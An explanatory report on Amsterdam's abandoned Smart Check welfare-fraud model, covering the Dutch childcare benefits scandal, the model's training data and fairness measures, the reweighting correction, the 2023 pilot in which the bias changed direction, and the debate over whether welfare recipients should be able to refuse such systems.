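From 2019, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and advocates, who told the city to stop. In a live pilot in 2023, the corrected model again wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it. People who worked on Smart Check and people who opposed it still disagree about whether the project needed more time or should never have started.

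### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam was cautious because the national government had already done great harm with a risk model. The Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to flag parents who might be committing childcare benefits fraud, and one of its inputs was whether a parent had Dutch nationality. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The algorithm's use came to light in 2019, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

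Compensation is still unfinished, and it has led to new mistakes. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), each received €30,000 or more, which adds up to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for the real victims. The ministry replied that nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reclaim the money.

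The government wants to make an offer by the end of 2027 to every victim entitled to extra compensation. Four in five choose to claim through a foundation called SGH, which completes about 300 cases a month and would have to complete at least 675 to meet that target (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). In November 2026 a court in The Hague found that the State had also acted unlawfully towards one mother's children and could have foreseen the harm that years of repayment demands would do to them (Van Arendonk, *Rechter oordeelt*, 2026).

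### What Smart Check was for

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. In those cases, Bodaar says, the city has "wrongly harassed people".

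The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and be right about more of them. It projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The model would take over the caseworker's first screening, but it could not refuse anyone. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, sets out what happened after a flag:

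1. An enforcement employee checked whether the application really deserved an investigation.
2. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion.
3. An employee from another department decided on the application.

The best outside evidence about Smart Check comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave the journalists the model and its documentation. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals. The city's results did not match exactly when it repeated parts of its own analysis, so small differences in the figures below deserve little weight.

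Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

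### Learning from past investigations

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn only about people somebody had already found suspicious. This is the selective labels problem again. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model would learn any past caseworker bias from such data. The city also admitted that its label, "investigation worthy", was open to subjective interpretation.

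Problems are also far more common in past investigations than in ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. If 7% of new applications deserved an investigation and they were otherwise like the old cases, an application scoring 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of deserving one, rather than 56%. A threshold that seemed demanding in the training data would therefore lead to investigations of many people whose applications did not deserve one.

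### Which wrong investigations to equalise

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model. The last row follows from its figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.4% | 66.7% |

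Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the measures in the first three rows, but Dutch applicants did on positive predictive value, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong.

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. Unlike the false positive rate, it divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is the main harm the model can do, and that groups should bear it equally. They thought positive predictive value was more about efficiency. Their measure is also practical, because investigators need to follow up only the people the model flags.

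But the gap looks smaller by the city's measure than by the false positive rate. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged according to the first, and 70% more likely according to the second. The table's figures imply that only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing worth investigating, compared with 53% of Dutch ones, so the wrong flags were concentrated on a smaller share of the group. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch one. An applicant who has filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the false positive rate.

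### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

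The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which public bodies rarely do, and found the opposite pattern. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The model had learned from their investigations but had not simply copied their pattern of mistakes.

The city reweighted its training data to correct the model. Training normally counts every past case equally, and reweighting makes some cases count more and others less. The table shows a common version of the method with invented numbers.

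| | Western, problem found | Western, nothing found | Non-Western, problem found | Non-Western, nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past investigations | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Weight of each case | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| Weighted total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Before weighting, investigators had found problems with 40% of Western applicants and 60% of non-Western ones. After weighting, the figure is 50% for both, so nationality no longer predicts whether investigators found a problem. The model doesn't use nationality as an input, but some of its inputs are correlated with nationality. If non-Western applicants tend to have more registered addresses, for example, having many addresses will now add less to the score.

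This worked on the old applications. The gaps between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The reweighting corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap in positive predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect from the impossibility results for COMPAS. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged before the reweighting, and their disadvantage increased afterwards. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

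### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The direction of the bias changed again:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First version, old applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
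| Reweighted version, old applications | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted version, pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right. According to the account of the final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes research, the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

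Both could be true if the city meant the proportion of flags that were wrong. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people and are wrong about 55, while the model flags 150 and is wrong about 80. The proportion of wrong flags falls from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people face a needless investigation. The model would then have failed to meet the city's aim of investigating fewer people.

Accounts also differ on what the pilot compared the model with. The MIT Technology Review article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model had fully replaced the old screening, so a direct comparison with caseworkers was impossible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city would have had to compare 2023's applicants with those of earlier years. Either way, the pilot did not support the 20% improvement seen in the internal tests.

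### Why the bias changed direction

The excess of flags is the easier result to explain. The model was trained on cases in which problems were common, and Lighthouse Reports concluded that the flagging threshold, which would have been simple to raise, was too low for ordinary applicants.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the bias, which may have arisen because the weights overcorrected. They cancelled a link between nationality and errors in old investigations, and part of that link may have come from whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If the link was weaker among the 2023 applicants, the model would still have discounted facts associated with non-Western applicants, and Dutch applicants would have scored relatively higher.

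Overshooting explains the change between men and women less well, because the city had not corrected for sex, but chance might explain it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. Even a model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men instead of 10%, the same 22% difference would be hard to attribute to chance. So the city may have been right to call the result for sex "inconclusive", but applicants still had no assurance that the model was treating them equally.

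### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model, but conceded that they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The council agreed in April 2024.

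The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered this in under three months, so cost alone was not a strong reason to abandon the project. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalls a colleague asking whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

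Caseworkers resumed the screening, with the biases the city had measured in their work. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who helped build the model, objects that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, and that it left their bias in place. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people do. One reason is that a single model repeats the same mistake across every application in the city, while caseworkers differ from one another. But a model's mistakes are easier to measure and correct, and Amsterdam has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. Groot Wassink required the city to be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition the caseworkers could not have met either.

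The city did plan to learn more about its caseworkers. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780*, a letter to the city council apparently drafted in 2024, Groot Wassink describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias plays a part. Random checks reveal how many problems there are among people nobody suspects, which the city could not learn from the caseworkers' records or Smart Check's training data.

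### Would better data have been enough?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its algorithms, thinks the faults could not be fixed. He argued that a model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, and one that is fair to migrant women may be unfair to those in certain postcodes. The pilot shows how hard such biases are to detect. Dividing its 1,600 applications by sex, two nationality groups, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups of about 67 people. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, each group would have six or seven mistakes, too few to compare reliably.

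That argument is about small samples, and a city could in principle collect more data. The old investigations found problems in more than 1,700 applications. If 7% of all applications have problems, finding that many through random checks would take about 24,000 investigations, nearly all of people who had done nothing wrong. Amsterdam had only about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024. The city could use lighter checks or pool its data with other cities, but it would still burden many innocent people, whom the model was meant to spare.

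The case is therefore good evidence that 3,400 past investigations were a poor basis for a fair model, but weaker evidence that nobody could build one. Even with more data, the city would still have had to choose which measure to equalise, and for which groups. IJmker calls these political questions, "something you cannot put into a checkbox". She and her colleagues learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

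Other European authorities have scrutinized their own systems less than Amsterdam did, which is largely why Amsterdam's failure is better documented. Rotterdam's model ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and it suspended the system after their findings. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, and campaigners have taken the French authorities to court. In Denmark, a contractor cited confidentiality when Amnesty International asked about its agreement with the welfare authorities, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

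### Who may refuse

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. In autumn 2021 the city presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council replied in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

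Some of the council's objections concerned the model's design, and the city acted on them by dropping age and using fewer inputs. The others would apply however accurate the model was. Since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, the council thought it disproportionate to process everybody's personal data to find them. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers' process was discriminatory too, but did not see that as a reason to accept the model.

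De Koning thought the group would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in it. A better objection to giving such a body a veto is that 15 people may not represent 35,000, and that refusing the model also affects the women whom caseworkers wrongly flag. But welfare applicants cannot go to another provider, as a bank's customers sometimes can. They suffer the consequences of every wrong flag, while most of the projected savings would have gone to the city. That gives them a strong claim to a say in how the city checks them, though not a right to avoid checks altogether.

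A survey suggests that officials should not guess what benefit recipients would accept. Researchers asked more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain whether they would take a faster decision on benefits from an AI system if it wrongly rejected more people. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports that recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients, who overestimated recipients' trust in AI even when paid for accurate guesses. Offering an appeal to a human made little difference. The choices were hypothetical and concerned awarding benefits rather than detecting fraud. Smart Check did not promise applicants a faster decision, so they had less to gain from it than the people in the survey.

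The Participation Council's refusal was not binding. The city continued the project for another 20 months, and Groot Wassink then stopped it because of the measured bias, not because recipients had rejected it. By 2024 the city had discontinued the council.

De Zwart has asked why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a model would raise some of the same worries about personal data and would also make mistakes, but someone it wrongly flagged might only get an unnecessary letter offering help. Welfare recipients would have far less reason to refuse this model.
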